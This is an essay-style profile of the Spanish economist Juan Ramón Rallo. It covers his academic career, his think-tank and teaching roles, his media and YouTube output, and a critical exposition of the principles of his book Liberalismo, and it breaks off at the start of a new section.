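# Juan Ramón Rallo: Career, Books and Political Philosophy

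## Education, the Instituto Juan de Mariana and university teaching

Juan Ramón Rallo Julián (born 1984) is a Spanish economist who wants to cut the state to a minimum. He teaches at university, writes books and newspaper columns, and discusses economics and politics on a large YouTube channel. He is a founding member and former director of the Instituto Juan de Mariana, a free-market think tank in Madrid.

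### Liberals, libertarians and the Austrian School

In Spain, *liberal* usually refers to people who hold that individual liberty, private property and free contract should limit what the state may do, whereas in the United States it refers to the centre-left. Even in Spain the word can be misunderstood. The jacket of Rallo's *Liberalismo* (2019), the book that sets out his political philosophy, lists some of the things readers may take it to mean: lower taxes, progressive views on drugs and euthanasia, friendliness to big companies, or simply support for democracy as it now exists. Rallo defines liberalism more narrowly, as a theory of the legal framework within which people can live as they choose, provided that they respect others. It leaves most questions of right and wrong in private life open. His liberalism opposes positions on the right as well as the left, and the jacket includes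 conservatism and nationalism among the rival programmes that the book criticises.

Libertarians are liberals who want much stricter limits on the state. Some want a minimal state that does little beyond defence, police and courts, and others want no state at all. Spaniards with libertarian views often still call themselves liberals, partly because the anarchist workers' movement adopted the word *libertario* long ago. Economipedia, a Spanish-language reference site, describes Rallo as a supporter of a minimal state and attributes to him a programme including low taxes, more flexible regulation and a smaller public role in health care, education, pensions and the environment.

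The Austrian School is a tradition in economics, not a political position. Carl Menger founded it in Vienna in the 1870s, and Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek were its best-known members in the twentieth century. Huerta de Soto (2024), in *La teoría austriaca del ciclo económico*, describes the school's central task as explaining how voluntary dealings between people tend to become coordinated without anyone directing them. On this account, every human action has an entrepreneurial side. People looking for a better use of their time or money discover facts that nobody had noticed, and their buying and selling passes those facts to others through prices. No ministry could collect the same knowledge, because much of it does not exist until somebody looks for it.

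These economic arguments give reasons to doubt that officials can plan production well, but someone who accepts them can still want a welfare state, because they do not settle whether officials may tax one person to help another. A liberal needs a moral argument about rights to answer that question, and Rallo later wrote one. His early academic work, though, was on economics, especially the Austrian theory of booms and recessions.

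In that theory, which goes back to Mises and Hayek, the cycle begins when banks lend more than the public has saved. The new credit pushes interest rates down. Firms take the low rates as a sign that savings are plentiful and begin long projects, such as housing developments, that will be profitable only if enough labour and materials remain available for years. But households have not put off their spending, so they continue to compete for the same resources. Costs rise, credit tightens, and many firms find that they cannot finish their projects or sell them at a profit. During the recession, workers and capital move out of the failed projects, so Austrian economists tend to oppose public spending that sustains those projects.

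An obvious objection is that investors who have lived through several booms should learn to distrust cheap credit. Moral hazard partly answers this, because a banker who expects the state to cover the losses has good reason to join the boom, even knowing how it is likely to end. This makes the theory more believable, but it moves some of the blame from mistaken signals to bad incentives.

### Law, economics and a thesis on the Great Recession

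Rallo has a law degree and a doctorate in economics. Both are listed on the jacket of *Liberalismo* and on *Liberalism*, a speaker's page from the Rafael del Pino Foundation, the Madrid organization that hosted the book's launch. He earned the doctorate at King Juan Carlos University, a public university in Madrid, under Jesús Huerta de Soto, a professor of political economy who is probably the most influential Austrian School economist in Spain. According to the author's note in his *La teoría austriaca del ciclo económico* (2025), Huerta de Soto has written twelve books, and his work has been translated into nearly twenty languages.

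Rallo was publishing on the financial crisis before he finished his doctorate. With Miguel Ángel Alonso Neira and Philipp Bagus, both earlier doctoral students of Huerta de Soto, he submitted an article on the subprime crisis to a journal in July 2009, and the journal accepted it in March 2010. *La crisis subprime a la luz de la teoría austriaca del ciclo* observed that the crisis had sent economists back to two older theories that seemed to fit the events, the Austrian theory and the "financial instability hypothesis" of the American economist Hyman Minsky. Minsky argued that years of calm encourage borrowers and lenders to take on ever riskier debts. Both theories describe a boom that leads to its own collapse, but they support opposite policies. Minsky wanted a large government and an active central bank to steady the economy, whereas an Austrian economist is likely to see the central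 bank as a cause of the trouble. The article's subtitle names credit expansion, errors of decision and moral hazard, so the analysis covered incentives as well as misleading interest rates.

The thesis took up the same subject on a larger scale. Its title, given in *Ph.D. Thesis*, Huerta de Soto's list of the doctorates he has supervised, shows that it applied the Austrian theory of the business cycle to the Great Recession. Rallo defended it on 9 March 2011 in the university's Department of Applied Economics I, and the five examiners voted unanimously for *summa cum laude*. The grade is weak evidence of how the thesis compared with others, since all of the more than forty candidates on the list, from 1997 to 2025, unanimously received a distinction or a *cum laude*.

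Rallo took his doctorate among people he already worked with. One of his examiners, Carlos Rodríguez Braun, had written *Una crisis y cinco errores* (2009), a book on the crisis, with him, and the two published a second book, *El liberalismo no es pecado*, in the year of the defence. Another examiner, Gabriel Calzada, was the founding president of the Instituto Juan de Mariana and had written his own thesis under Huerta de Soto in 2004, on the theory of private defence through insurance companies. By 2021 the circle was established enough to be a research topic itself, when Cristóbal Matarán López defended a thesis on "the Madrid Austrian School", also supervised by Huerta de Soto.

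### The Instituto Juan de Mariana

Several members of this circle had by then founded the Instituto Juan de Mariana outside the university. *Gabriel Calzada*, a speaker profile from the libertarian conference LibertyCon, names Calzada as the institute's founding president. Francisco Capella was another founder, and the Rafael del Pino Foundation's *Free Market Road Show Madrid 2019* (2019), the programme of a May 2019 conference, lists Rallo as a founding member. The institute celebrated its tenth anniversary in 2016, so Rallo was in his early twenties when it began.

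The Instituto Juan de Mariana aims to study public affairs and win people over to free markets. Its *Memoria anual* (2019) states that it accepts no money from any government or political party, to keep its independence. This rule does not cover political sympathies. Before the 2019 Madrid regional election, when Rallo was no longer director, the institute invited candidates of the centre and the right to breakfast with some of its members. It hosted those of Ciudadanos, a centrist party, and Vox, a radical-right party.

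The institute is named after Juan de Mariana, a Jesuit of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. He wrote against kings who taxed their subjects or debased the coinage without consent, defended the right to overthrow a tyrant, and was imprisoned under Philip III. Spanish liberals claim him as a forerunner. At a ceremony in Toledo cathedral in 2016, the economist Ángel Fernández Álvarez argued that Mariana's ideas had reached John Locke, who owned some of his books, and through Locke the founders of the United States. Owning the books is modest evidence of influence, and Fernández Álvarez acknowledged that Locke's treatises on government do not cite the Spanish scholastics. He attributed this to the danger of quoting Catholics in England at the time. Mariana's views were also not entirely libertarian. According to Fernández Álvarez's summary, he expected a limited government to build some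 infrastructure and relieve the poor.

Rallo was director of the institute at the time of that ceremony, on 16 April 2016. He opened the day and then lectured on Mariana and liberalism, according to the programme reproduced in *Oxford University Press publica su Handbook of Austrian Economics* (2016), a news round-up in the Austrian School journal *Procesos de Mercado*. About 150 people came. Rallo had left the post by about December 2018, when Eduardo Fernández Luiña became director and Irune Ariño deputy director.

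Rallo was directing research for the institute well before 2016. In January 2012 it published a report under his direction whose title translates as "Spain: at the bottom for employment and at the top for taxes". The report criticised the new conservative government of the Partido Popular, which had raised income tax on 30 December 2011, in the middle of the crisis. According to the account in Procesos de Mercado, the report argued that Spanish rates had already been too high for a healthy recovery, though comparable with those of Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and that the increase put them among the highest in Europe. Comparing rates could show that Spain taxed an extra euro of income heavily, which matters for the incentive to work and invest, but not how much Spaniards paid overall, since that also depends on exemptions and on how many people have an income to tax. The report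 made clear that the institute opposed tax rises whichever party passed them.

The institute also regularly produced economic forecasts through its Observatorio de Coyuntura Económica, which monitored the Spanish economy. In the second half of 2015, the observatory led to the creation of UFM Market Trends, a platform at Universidad Francisco Marroquín, a private university in Guatemala. The platform published quarterly reports on Spain and other countries and followed the economies of the eurozone, the United States, China and Japan.

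Most of the institute's work was informal teaching. According to the 2019 report, the new management had inherited the weekly talks, advanced seminars, "liberty week" and summer university. By then the summer university was in its fourteenth edition and the annual day on finance and investment in its fifth. In 2019 the institute had 292 members and held 62 events for about 2,000 people. Its 31 weekly talks drew 730 people in total, or about two dozen per talk, while its videos had more than 1.5 million views.

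Rallo remained a regular speaker after giving up the directorship. In 2019 he appeared at the institute's congress on Austrian economics, taught at the summer university and presented *Liberalismo* to an audience of 120. That year the institute and Deusto, Rallo's publisher, released Spanish editions of works by Chandran Kukathas and Michael Huemer in their joint book series. Rallo cites both philosophers in the opening chapter of *Liberalismo*.

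### Teaching posts

In April 2019, according to the jacket of *Liberalismo*, Rallo was teaching economics at OMMA, Universidad Francisco Marroquín (UFM), IE University and IE Business School. OMMA is an online teaching centre in Madrid. *David Sanz Bas*, UFM's profile of another teacher, gives its full name as the Center for Advanced Online Studies of Madrid Manuel Ayau. Ayau was the Guatemalan businessman who founded UFM. The university also has a centre in Madrid, where the institute held many of its events in 2019, so Rallo could have taught for UFM without moving to Guatemala. IE University, a private Spanish university best known for its business school, is the only employer listed without a liberal mission.

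The publisher's sheet for the same book, Deusto's *Liberalismo* (2019), includes a later biography of Rallo, which must date from 2022 or after because it mentions his book *Anti-Marx*, published that year. It adds a more senior post, dean of the undergraduate school at Universidad de las Hespérides, and lists him as a professor at Universidad Francisco Marroquín and IE University, but no longer lists OMMA.

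Hespérides is a private university in the Canary Islands. Its founder and president is Calzada, a former president of Universidad Francisco Marroquín. In February 2019 the regional government sent the Parlamento de Canarias a bill to recognise the university, *De reconocimiento de la universidad privada Universidad de las Hespérides* (2019). The law followed on 9 April, by coincidence the day *Liberalismo* came out. The university opened later, and during its first teaching year Calzada told Schweizer Monat, in the interview *Europe is decaying*, that it was a hybrid university, with physical campuses but also everything students need to complete a degree from home.

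The stated aims of a foundation that supports the university include promoting the values of "free and responsible" people and of freedom in education, according to BOE's *Resolución de 30 de octubre de 2024* (2024), published in Spain's official gazette. Calzada chairs the foundation's board, and his deputy is Gonzalo Melián, whose doctoral thesis Calzada supervised jointly with Huerta de Soto and the American economist Peter Boettke. Rallo was not one of the four trustees at that date. An earlier notice, BOE (2024), lists the same people as trustees of a foundation with a remit to support both Hespérides and the Manuel Ayau centre.

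Neither of Rallo's biographies gives the year in which he began any post, and the later one is undated, so it does not prove that he still held all three in 2026. Apart from IE University, the institutions where he has taught share his liberalism. At Hespérides, he moved from teaching courses to running the school where undergraduates take them.

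## Newspaper columns, television and the YouTube channel

By 2005, the year he turned 21, Rallo was writing for Libertad Digital, an online newspaper founded in 2000 by the broadcaster Federico Jiménez Losantos and several colleagues. It supported free markets and fiercely opposed the Socialist Party (PSOE), which then governed Spain. Rallo later wrote for Vozpópuli, another online newspaper, La Razón, a conservative print daily, and El Confidencial, an online paper whose readers are less likely to share his politics. His column there is called *Laissez faire*, half of an old French slogan against state interference in trade. His YouTube channel uses the full slogan, "Laissez faire, laissez passer", as its description.

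A typical column runs to several hundred words on one piece of news, such as a tax proposal or a minister's remark. Rallo often accepts a politician's stated aim but argues that the measure will defeat it. Some of his early columns went further and called for the state to give up a whole field of activity.

### A legal market in organs

In 2005 Rallo argued in Libertad Digital for a legal market in human organs. Spanish law forbids payment for them. The liberal case for such a market usually rests on four premises:

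1. A person's body belongs to that person, not to the state or to society.
2. People may give away what belongs to them. The law already accepts this for some organs, since a living person may donate a kidney.
3. If a gift is permissible, payment does not make it wrong, provided that both sides agree to the terms.
4. Patients die on waiting lists because too few people donate, and payment would persuade more people to do so.

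If all four premises are true, the ban prevents an exchange that both parties want and causes deaths. The fourth premise is a prediction that could prove false if payment discouraged people who now donate for free. The case is hard to make in Spain because the country has for decades had one of the world's highest rates of donation from the dead without paying anyone.

Most moral criticism targets the third premise. *Venta y donación de órganos en la ley de ablación e implantes* (Mocoroa, 2014), a study of Argentina's transplant law, examines two such criticisms, the "Kantian argument" and the "exploitation argument". Kant held that things have a price, whereas persons have a dignity that nothing can replace. On this view, someone who sells a kidney treats part of a person as a thing. But a kidney is not a person, and it is hard to explain why selling one would damage the seller's dignity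 if donating one does not.

The exploitation argument is that in an unequal society most organ sellers will be poor, and buyers will profit from their need. *Por qué no podemos comercializar nuestros órganos*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Voz, notes that this is a criticism of the unjust conditions, not of the sale. A supporter of the market can add that a ban leaves poor people just as poor and takes away one of their options.

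That reply is weaker than it looks. Once kidneys have a price, a lender or a relative can press a debtor to sell one. The new option can therefore harm people who would have preferred never to face the question, because they now have to refuse. This is probably the most serious difficulty for a liberal, because it concerns pressure on free choice and requires no theory of what the body is for. It is a much weaker objection to paying for organs taken after death, since nobody has to give up a working kidney.

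The philosopher Michael Sandel has a different objection, which would apply even between free and equal people. As La Voz explains, he thinks buying and selling corrupts some goods. A kidney works equally well whether or not anyone paid for it, so any corruption would have to be in how people regard themselves and one another. Rallo's liberalism leaves little room for this argument because it does not allow the law to ban a sale merely for offending a shared ideal of the body.

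### Public television and the break with TVE

In 2013 Rallo called for the closure of all public television. That November, Valencia's regional government shut its public broadcaster, Canal Nou, after a court annulled its plan to dismiss most of the staff.

The usual argument for closing public television channels starts from the fact that taxpayers pay for them whether or not they watch, so the state needs a good reason to take their money. Entertainment is not one, because commercial channels offer plenty of it. News might be, but a government with influence over a channel's managers has a motive to shape its coverage. By 2013 critics had complained for years of propaganda, waste and falling audiences at Spain's public channels, above all the regional ones. If those complaints are fair, taxpayers are paying for programmes they could get elsewhere or would be better off without.

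In *¿Son necesarias las televisiones públicas en España?*, López Jordán (2013) defended public channels by arguing that information is a right and not only merchandise. López Jordán held that the owner of a media company may run it for profit, but that the right to information belongs to citizens and public television exists to serve them. A liberal can accept this right but question what it requires. If it is a right to seek and receive information without censorship, the state only has to not interfere. López Jordán needs the stronger claim that someone must supply citizens with reliable news. Even then, the state could subsidise reporting without owning a channel.

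A better argument for public news is economic. Reporting that exposes a corrupt official benefits everyone in a region, including people who never watch it. A channel funded by advertising earns nothing from those who don't watch, so it will tend to do less of this reporting than the public would want. Broadcasting in a small language has a similar problem. After Canal Nou closed, no commercial channel of comparable size replaced it in Valencian before a new public one, À Punt, began regular broadcasts in 2018. That doesn't show whether viewers cared enough about the gap to justify the cost of filling it.

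Rallo's own work on public television ended soon afterwards, in September 2014, when the state broadcaster, TVE, stopped his appearances on one of its morning programmes. UGT, one of Spain's two largest trade unions, reportedly requested this. The union represents TVE staff, who would have lost their jobs if Rallo's proposal had become policy.

No commentator has a right to appear on television, and a believer in free contract could hardly object if a private channel dropped a guest. But the law requires TVE to reflect a range of opinion. If it removed Rallo for wanting to close it, his removal supports his case against public television. He had to help pay for TVE whether or not he appeared on it, so critics would have a weak case if they called him inconsistent for appearing on a channel he wanted to abolish.

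UGT also thought that TVE was under political control. By June 2015 it had complained to the competition authority about *Así de claro*, a new TVE debate programme unconnected to Rallo. According to La Marea's *UGT demanda al programa de Buruaga ante Competencia* (2015), the union claimed that the programme's only purpose was to manipulate information, and that it put TVE's schedule at the service of the governing Partido Popular. It also objected that an outside company produced the programme, although the broadcaster's rules reserve news programmes for its own staff. UGT wanted the staff to regain control of the news, whereas Rallo wanted no public channel at all.

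Rallo continued to appear on commercial television. TheTVDB, an online database of programmes, lists him in three spring 2021 episodes of *laSexta Noche*, a long Saturday-night interview and debate programme on the channel laSexta. The episode of 17 April, shortly before a regional election in Madrid, also featured the region's conservative president, Isabel Díaz Ayuso, and her Socialist rival, Ángel Gabilondo. On 1 and 15 May Rallo appeared with Gonzalo Bernardos, an economist at the University of Barcelona. The other guests on those nights included the mayor of Barcelona, Ada Colau.

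### The growth of the YouTube channel

An economist on such a television programme has a few minutes between other guests, but about once a day Rallo talks on YouTube for a quarter of an hour without interruption.

He opened the channel on 29 July 2010. By 10 November 2024 it had 778,000 subscribers, almost 217 million views and about 2,500 videos, according to *Juan Ramón Rallo YouTube Channel Stats* (2024), a page by the YouTube tracking company vidIQ. Since opening, it had gained an average of about 150 subscribers and 42,000 views a day. In the last thirty days of that period, it gained more than 500 subscribers and about 215,000 views a day, much faster than in its early years. Rallo was also publishing just over seven videos a week, about twice his average since 2010.

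The channel's audience varies a great deal with the news. The channel had 3.2 million views in the first ten days of November 2024, about as many as in the previous twenty days. Floods had killed more than 200 people in the province of Valencia on 29 October, and Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November. Both events were likely to draw viewers to a daily commentary channel, though the daily totals do not show which videos people watched.

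The number of subscribers overstates the audience for an ordinary video. The channel posts about one new video a day and gets 215,000 daily views, some of them on older videos, so a typical new video probably gets around 200,000 views at most. That is about a quarter of the number of subscribers, and some of those views come from non-subscribers.

The table compares Rallo's channel with two other Spanish channels, those of the Instituto Juan de Mariana and Daniel Lacalle, an economist and fund manager who also defends free markets. The figures come from Rallo's page, vidIQ's *Instituto Juan de Mariana YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) and vidIQ's *Daniel Lacalle YouTube Channel Stats* (2025).

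| | Rallo | Instituto Juan de Mariana | Lacalle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of figures | 10 November 2024 | 31 May 2025 | 9 May 2025 |
| Opened | July 2010 | January 2013 | August 2016 |
| Subscribers | 778,000 | 118,000 | 419,000 |
| Total views | 216.8 million | 17.8 million | – |
| Videos | 2,500 | 1,920 | 1,750 |
| New videos a week | 7.25 | 2.75 | – |
| Average length | 15 minutes | 40 minutes | – |

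Rallo and the institute he once directed each publish about 109 minutes of video a week. The institute puts out long recordings, while Rallo makes short videos about the day's news. His channel had nearly as many views on an average day in the autumn of 2024 as the institute's had in all of May 2025. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a view of a short video counts as much as a view of a long lecture. Even so, Rallo reaches far more people online than the institute does. Lacalle's audience is closer in size to Rallo's, and he has a separate channel in English.

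### Commentary, interviews and the podcast

Most of the videos are short commentaries. A fan who uses the name Free Cuban republishes the audio as an unofficial podcast, and the recent episodes listed on Rephonic's *Audios Juan Ramón Rallo* give a good idea of the subjects. In one, Rallo attacks the PSOE for refusing to adjust income tax for inflation. Suppose a higher tax rate begins at €20,000, and someone who earns exactly that gets a 10 per cent rise after prices have also risen by 10 per cent. The salary buys no more than before, but €2,000 of it is now taxed at the higher rate. The government collects a larger share of the same real income without a vote on tax rates. In the title, Rallo calls this "silent plunder", a stronger claim than the arithmetic alone supports. Someone who thinks the state should raise more money could accept the calculation and object only to the lack of a vote.

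In another commentary, which follows the pattern of his columns, Rallo responds to left-wing parties that want higher taxes on housing to discourage speculation and make homes cheaper. He argues that the taxes will only make homes less affordable. That is likely if a tax discourages people from building or letting homes, but a tax on empty homes could have the opposite effect because it gives owners a reason to sell or find tenants.

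A third video puts Spain's "real" public debt at more than 600 per cent of GDP, instead of about 100 per cent. That total presumably includes pensions the state has promised but not yet paid, which are real commitments that the official figure leaves out. But a single total hides an important difference, because parliament can change pension rules by passing a law, whereas it cannot reduce what it owes to bondholders without defaulting.

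Some videos also carry advertising. The description of the income tax video directs people to a service that checks their past tax returns, and the description of the public debt video mentions an investment fund available through the broker Freedom24. Both products relate to worries that the videos raise, so viewers have a reason to judge the products separately from the arguments.

The interviews give more space to other people's ideas. In one, Rallo talks to Pablo Melchor, who wrote *Altruismo racional*, about the place of philanthropy in a free and prosperous society. The subject matters to someone who wants a minimal state, because private giving would have to replace some public welfare.

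Rallo's official podcast is hosted on Acast. My Podcast Data's *Podcast de Juan Ramón Rallo* gives a total of 2,000 episodes, and the ones it lists last between 8 and 16 minutes, much like the videos. A new episode came out every day from 9 to 14 January 2023. The first was about the attempted coup in Brazil the day before. Two dealt with the motorcycle racer Jorge Lorenzo, who had won a long dispute with the Spanish tax authorities, and two with Latin American currencies and left-wing leaders. In the last, Lacalle interviewed Rallo about his book *Anti-Marx*.

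The speed of this work affects its quality. In March 2025 the deputy prime minister, María Jesús Montero, criticised the presumption of innocence after a court overturned the footballer Dani Alves's conviction for rape. The title of Rallo's episode attributed her position to the whole PSOE. This presented one politician's remark as party policy, although the title had some basis because Montero was the party's deputy leader.

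Rallo's regular coverage of Latin America suits an audience that extends well beyond Spain. Rephonic lists the fan-made podcast in Apple's charts for political programmes in Chile and Argentina as well as Spain. The official podcast ranked between 183rd and 200th on Spotify in Spain on several days in February and March 2026.

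## The ten principles of Liberalismo

Rallo set out the political philosophy behind his columns and videos in *Liberalismo*, which Deusto published in April 2019. The full title translates as "Liberalism: the 10 basic principles of the liberal political order". The first part has a chapter on each principle. In the second part, Rallo summarises the principles, uses them to criticise other ideologies, and applies them to disputes such as those over abortion, surrogacy, euthanasia, immigration and self-determination.

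Rallo defines liberalism as a theory of the legal framework only, which makes it what the jacket calls a "minimalist" political philosophy. A liberal in this sense can think that prostitution is degrading and still oppose a law against it. The philosophy places few demands on private conduct, but it would rule out much of what European states now do.

Many people who call themselves liberals would reject this definition. Rallo counts social democracy among liberalism's rivals, whereas the American philosopher John Rawls built a liberal theory that includes redistribution to the worst off. Colella (2025) criticises the Ibero-American right in general for reducing a varied tradition to a single doctrine. *Ni verdaderos ni falsos*, an article in a Chilean journal, quotes the British philosopher John Gray's remark that self-described liberals normally deny the name to others in the same tradition.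 Rallo denies it to neoliberalism, which is also on his list of rivals. His former supervisor Huerta de Soto told Acrata (2023) that "neoliberalism" is merely a term of abuse and that true liberalism needs no prefix.

### How the principles fit together

1. **Political individualism.** Individuals hold rights, and a political order is good or bad according to how it affects each of them.
2. **Legal equality.** Everyone has the same rights, regardless of religion, race, sex, sexual orientation or nationality.
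3. **Personal liberty.** People may live as they choose, provided that they respect the rights of others.
4. **Private property.** People may control things that they acquired justly, and may keep others from using them.
5. **Contractual autonomy.** People may create new rights and duties among themselves by agreement.
6. **Reparation of harm.** Anyone who violates another person's rights must make good the damage.
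7. **Freedom of association.** People may form groups with their own rules, and nobody has to join one.
8. **Free market.** People may produce, buy and sell on whatever terms they agree.
9. **Limited government.** The government exists to protect these rights and has no natural authority beyond that.
10. **Globalisation.** The same rights hold across borders, so people may trade and cooperate with foreigners as they do with neighbours.

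Individualism and equality determine who has rights. Liberty, property, contract and reparation define those rights, and the book's jacket presents free association and free trade as the result of people exercising them. Someone who owns a van and may make contracts can already sell deliveries or start a firm with a friend, so the principles of the free market and freedom of association add little. Globalisation follows from legal equality, because a foreigner has the same rights as a citizen. Government comes late in the order because its powers must be consistent with the earlier principles. Rallo gives it the longest chapter, at 33 pages, compared with six for contracts.

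### Rights and licences

Rallo takes his definition of a right from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who published it in 1913. Person A has a right against person B if B owes A a duty to do or not do something. A has a licence to do something if A has no duty not to do it, so nobody else has a right to prevent it.

A boxer, for example, has a licence to hit an opponent but not a right to, because the opponent has no duty to stand still and take the punch. Someone with a right of way across an estate is in a stronger position, because the owner has a duty to let that person through.

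In a society where people had only licences, neither attacking a neighbour nor fighting back would be wrong, so the stronger person would win. Rallo calls this the law of the jungle. He argues that individuals can be sovereign over their own lives only if other people have duties towards them.

This argument establishes that people need some rights, but not which ones. A right to be left alone obliges everyone else not to interfere, while a right to medical care obliges them to provide it or pay for it. Both fit Hohfeld's definition, and Rallo acknowledges that political individualism is in principle compatible with many types of rights. Legal equality does not decide which rights people have either, since a state could give every resident the same right to medical care. The case against the welfare state therefore has to come from the principles of liberty and property.

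### Why the individual is the measure

The first chapter, which a blog put into English in 2020 as Rallo's *Liberalism (Chapter 1)*, argues that politics should start from the individual and not from the group, nature or God. The argument has four premises:

1. Groups, nature and God have value for politics only in so far as individuals value them.
2. Individuals have different values and plans, and need not share any impersonal standard that outranks their own.
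3. Anyone who judges a political order by the good of the nation or the will of God is therefore applying the standard of some individuals, which others may not share.
4. Each person is separate and has only one life. Forcing someone to serve another person's standard uses that person for the benefit of others.

Rallo concludes that a political order should be accountable to each individual. He takes the fourth premise from Robert Nozick, the American philosopher whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known defence of a minimal state.

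A religious believer will reject the first premise, since on most accounts God does not depend on human approval. Rallo cites the Dutch Calvinist theologian Abraham Kuyper, who held that authority over people cannot come from people and that governments rule by the grace of God. Kuyper and Rallo agree that nobody is born with authority over anyone else. But Rallo disagrees with Kuyper's claim that obeying God leaves a person's dignity intact, because he thinks that in practice the believer ends up obeying whoever interprets God's will.

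Rallo's treatment of nature is weaker. The American ecologist Aldo Leopold held that an action is right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things. Rallo replies that these are human standards. Only humans apply them, but that doesn't mean a forest matters only because humans care about it. Humans also devised the standards we use to judge animal suffering, and an animal's pain would still matter if nobody cared about it.

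A better defence of his conclusion needs no theory of what has value. People disagree deeply about God and nature. A legal order that protects individuals lets Calvinists live as Calvinists and conservationists buy land and leave it wild, whereas a Calvinist state would force its faith on everyone. This is a good argument for toleration, but it works less well for nature, because one owner's decision to drain a marsh can destroy something that other people, and other species, cannot replace.

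### What individualism does not mean

Rallo separates political individualism from three other views that critics often attribute to liberals.

Social atomism is the view that society consists only of individuals who act without outside influence. Rallo accepts that groups exist and shape who people are, and quotes Mises's statement that human beings are inconceivable in isolation. He claims only that groups are valuable because they meet the needs of their members. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor objects to this kind of liberalism in "Atomism" (1979). He argues that if people can learn to choose their own lives only in a society with certain schools, families and customs, then anyone who values that ability has a duty to help sustain the society. Rallo's claim about the value of groups does not answer Taylor, who could accept that only individuals matter in the end and still conclude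 that they owe something to the institutions that formed them. A liberal would have to show that people will support those institutions voluntarily.

Rallo argues that judging laws by their effects on individuals does not imply ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own well-being. As Hayek pointed out, people also want what is good for their families and friends. A society of egoists might even be bad for its own members.

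Ethical subjectivism is the view that moral statements only express preferences. Rallo says that a liberal can reject this view and hold that liberal principles are objectively true. He needs this option because, if every moral standard were merely a personal preference, his complaint that a theocracy forces some people's preferences on others would apply to liberalism too. But if liberals may claim objective truth, so may Kuyper, and the two sides then have to argue over which claim is right.

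### Children, animals, embryos and robots

Rallo calls the human being the moral subject of liberalism, but he bases rights on agency, the capacity to deliberately form and pursue one's own life plans. Rights protect what Nozick called the "moral space" in which an agent can do this. Full rights belong to those who can decide how to use their own rights and accept the rights of others, typically conscious adults who are responsible for their actions.

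Rallo gives two reasons for granting some rights to beings who fall short of this. One is that they may be able to act in certain areas of life but not others. Children and elderly people who have lost some of their abilities have a right to life, for example, but a guardian decides for them whether to sell a house. Some animals might qualify too. They have very little capacity to plan, and still less to plan around the rights of others, but Rallo thinks this could be enough for some right. He mentions the right to life or at least protection from torture, which some defenders of animals want.

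In a single sentence on page 21 of the Deusto edition, he adds that future robots might also come to hold some rights if they can recognise themselves as autonomous agents in drawing up plans for their existence. He does not say that any existing machine qualifies, or how to tell whether one does. This follows from his definition, since a being that makes and pursues its own plans is an agent whatever it is made of. By the same reasoning, a robot that could also understand and respect other people's rights would seem to deserve full rights, although Rallo does not go that far.

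His other reason is the potential to act. Embryos and people in a coma cannot act, but they may become able to, so they could have rights that protect this development, such as a right to life, or even a right to support from whoever is responsible for their situation. However, a person in a coma already has plans, which an accident interrupted, whereas an embryo has never had any, so someone could accept the coma patient's rights and deny the embryo's.

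Neither reason covers a human being who cannot act and never will, such as a baby born without most of its brain. Most people think such a baby has at least a right not to suffer cruelty. Rallo says there are "at least" two reasons, so he could add another, perhaps the capacity to feel. But that would extend rights to many more animals and make agency less central to his theory.

He leaves several of these questions open in the chapter and cites liberals on both sides. Murray Rothbard, an American economist of the Austrian School, opposed animal rights, while Nozick and Huemer defended them. The novelist Ayn Rand denied that embryos have rights, but the Spanish liberal Albert Esplugas thinks they have some. Rallo advises each liberal to look for the answer that best fits the evidence from other disciplines and then join a political community that applies liberal principles in line with that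 answer.

This is a generous way to handle disagreement among adults, who can choose where to live, but embryos and pigs have no such choice. If pigs have a right not to be tortured, a community that allows torture violates that right, and a kinder community elsewhere does not help them.

### Equality before the law

In the second chapter, also on the blog as *Liberalism (Chapter 2)*, Rallo derives legal equality from individual sovereignty. If each person is sovereign in the same way, nobody has a basis for claiming more rights than anyone else. He illustrates this with a letter from the American abolitionist Frederick Douglass to the man who had owned him. Douglass wrote that he took nothing from his owner by escaping, because his abilities had always belonged to himself.

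Rallo objects to all legal privilege, in the literal sense of a law for particular people. He therefore opposes affirmative action, such as posts reserved for women or ethnic minorities. He argues that past legal inequality justifies legal equality now, not a new inequality in the other direction. In his view, an identifiable victim may still claim reparation from the person who harmed them.

Supporters of affirmative action can reply that this leaves out much of the damage. When a state kept women out of universities, it harmed millions of them, and their daughters grew up with less money and fewer contacts as a result. Few of the officials responsible are still alive to pay compensation. Rallo could insist that the state itself owes reparation, but then today's taxpayers would pay for wrongs they did not commit, which is also hard to justify on individualist grounds.

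The jacket lists feminism among the rival programmes, although in this chapter Rallo approvingly cites Mary Wollstonecraft, John Stuart Mill and the liberal feminist Wendy McElroy. He presumably means feminists who want the law to treat men and women differently.

### Liberty and property

Liberals usually defend rights of non-interference by pointing out that everyone can respect them at the same time. A person can refrain from robbing millions of people without doing anything, but providing them with housing would take labour and materials, and somebody would have to give up other plans to supply them. Critics reply that protection from robbery also takes resources, since it requires police and courts. Rights of non-interference do differ from rights to goods such as housing, but less than liberals often suggest.

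Property raises a harder problem, which Rallo's distinction between rights and licences makes clear. Suppose nobody owns a field, so everyone has a licence to walk across it. If Ana fences it and plants wheat, and the law recognises her as the owner, everyone else acquires a duty to keep out, though none of them agreed to it. Egalitarians such as the philosopher G. A. Cohen have used cases like this to argue that private property restricts liberty as well as protecting it.

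Rallo does not defend every existing fortune. Arturo Damm, a Mexican economist, taught a course on the book, and Video Highlight's *2 sesión Los diez principios básicos del orden político liberal*, an automatic summary of one lecture, outlines the rules for a just title. A just title begins with first occupation or a voluntary transfer from the previous owner. Damm adds that long, unchallenged possession can also create a title. Under these rules, people who received land from a conqueror who seized it have no just title to it, at least until enough time has passed. The rules don't explain why Ana's arrival should bind people who came later.

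The best liberal explanation goes back to the idea of the agent. People cannot carry out long plans unless they can count on keeping the things those plans require. Ana will not plant wheat if anyone may harvest it. But people without property also need things to carry out plans, so the same reasoning gives them some claim to help. Loren Lomasky, the American philosopher whom Rallo cites for his definition of the agent, accepted a limited form of this conclusion in *Persons, Rights, and the Moral Community* (1987), where he held that people with no other way of getting what they need may have a right to assistance. Rallo therefore needs a further reason to oppose state welfare, and his case against a basic income is partly an attempt to provide one.

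### Making good the damage

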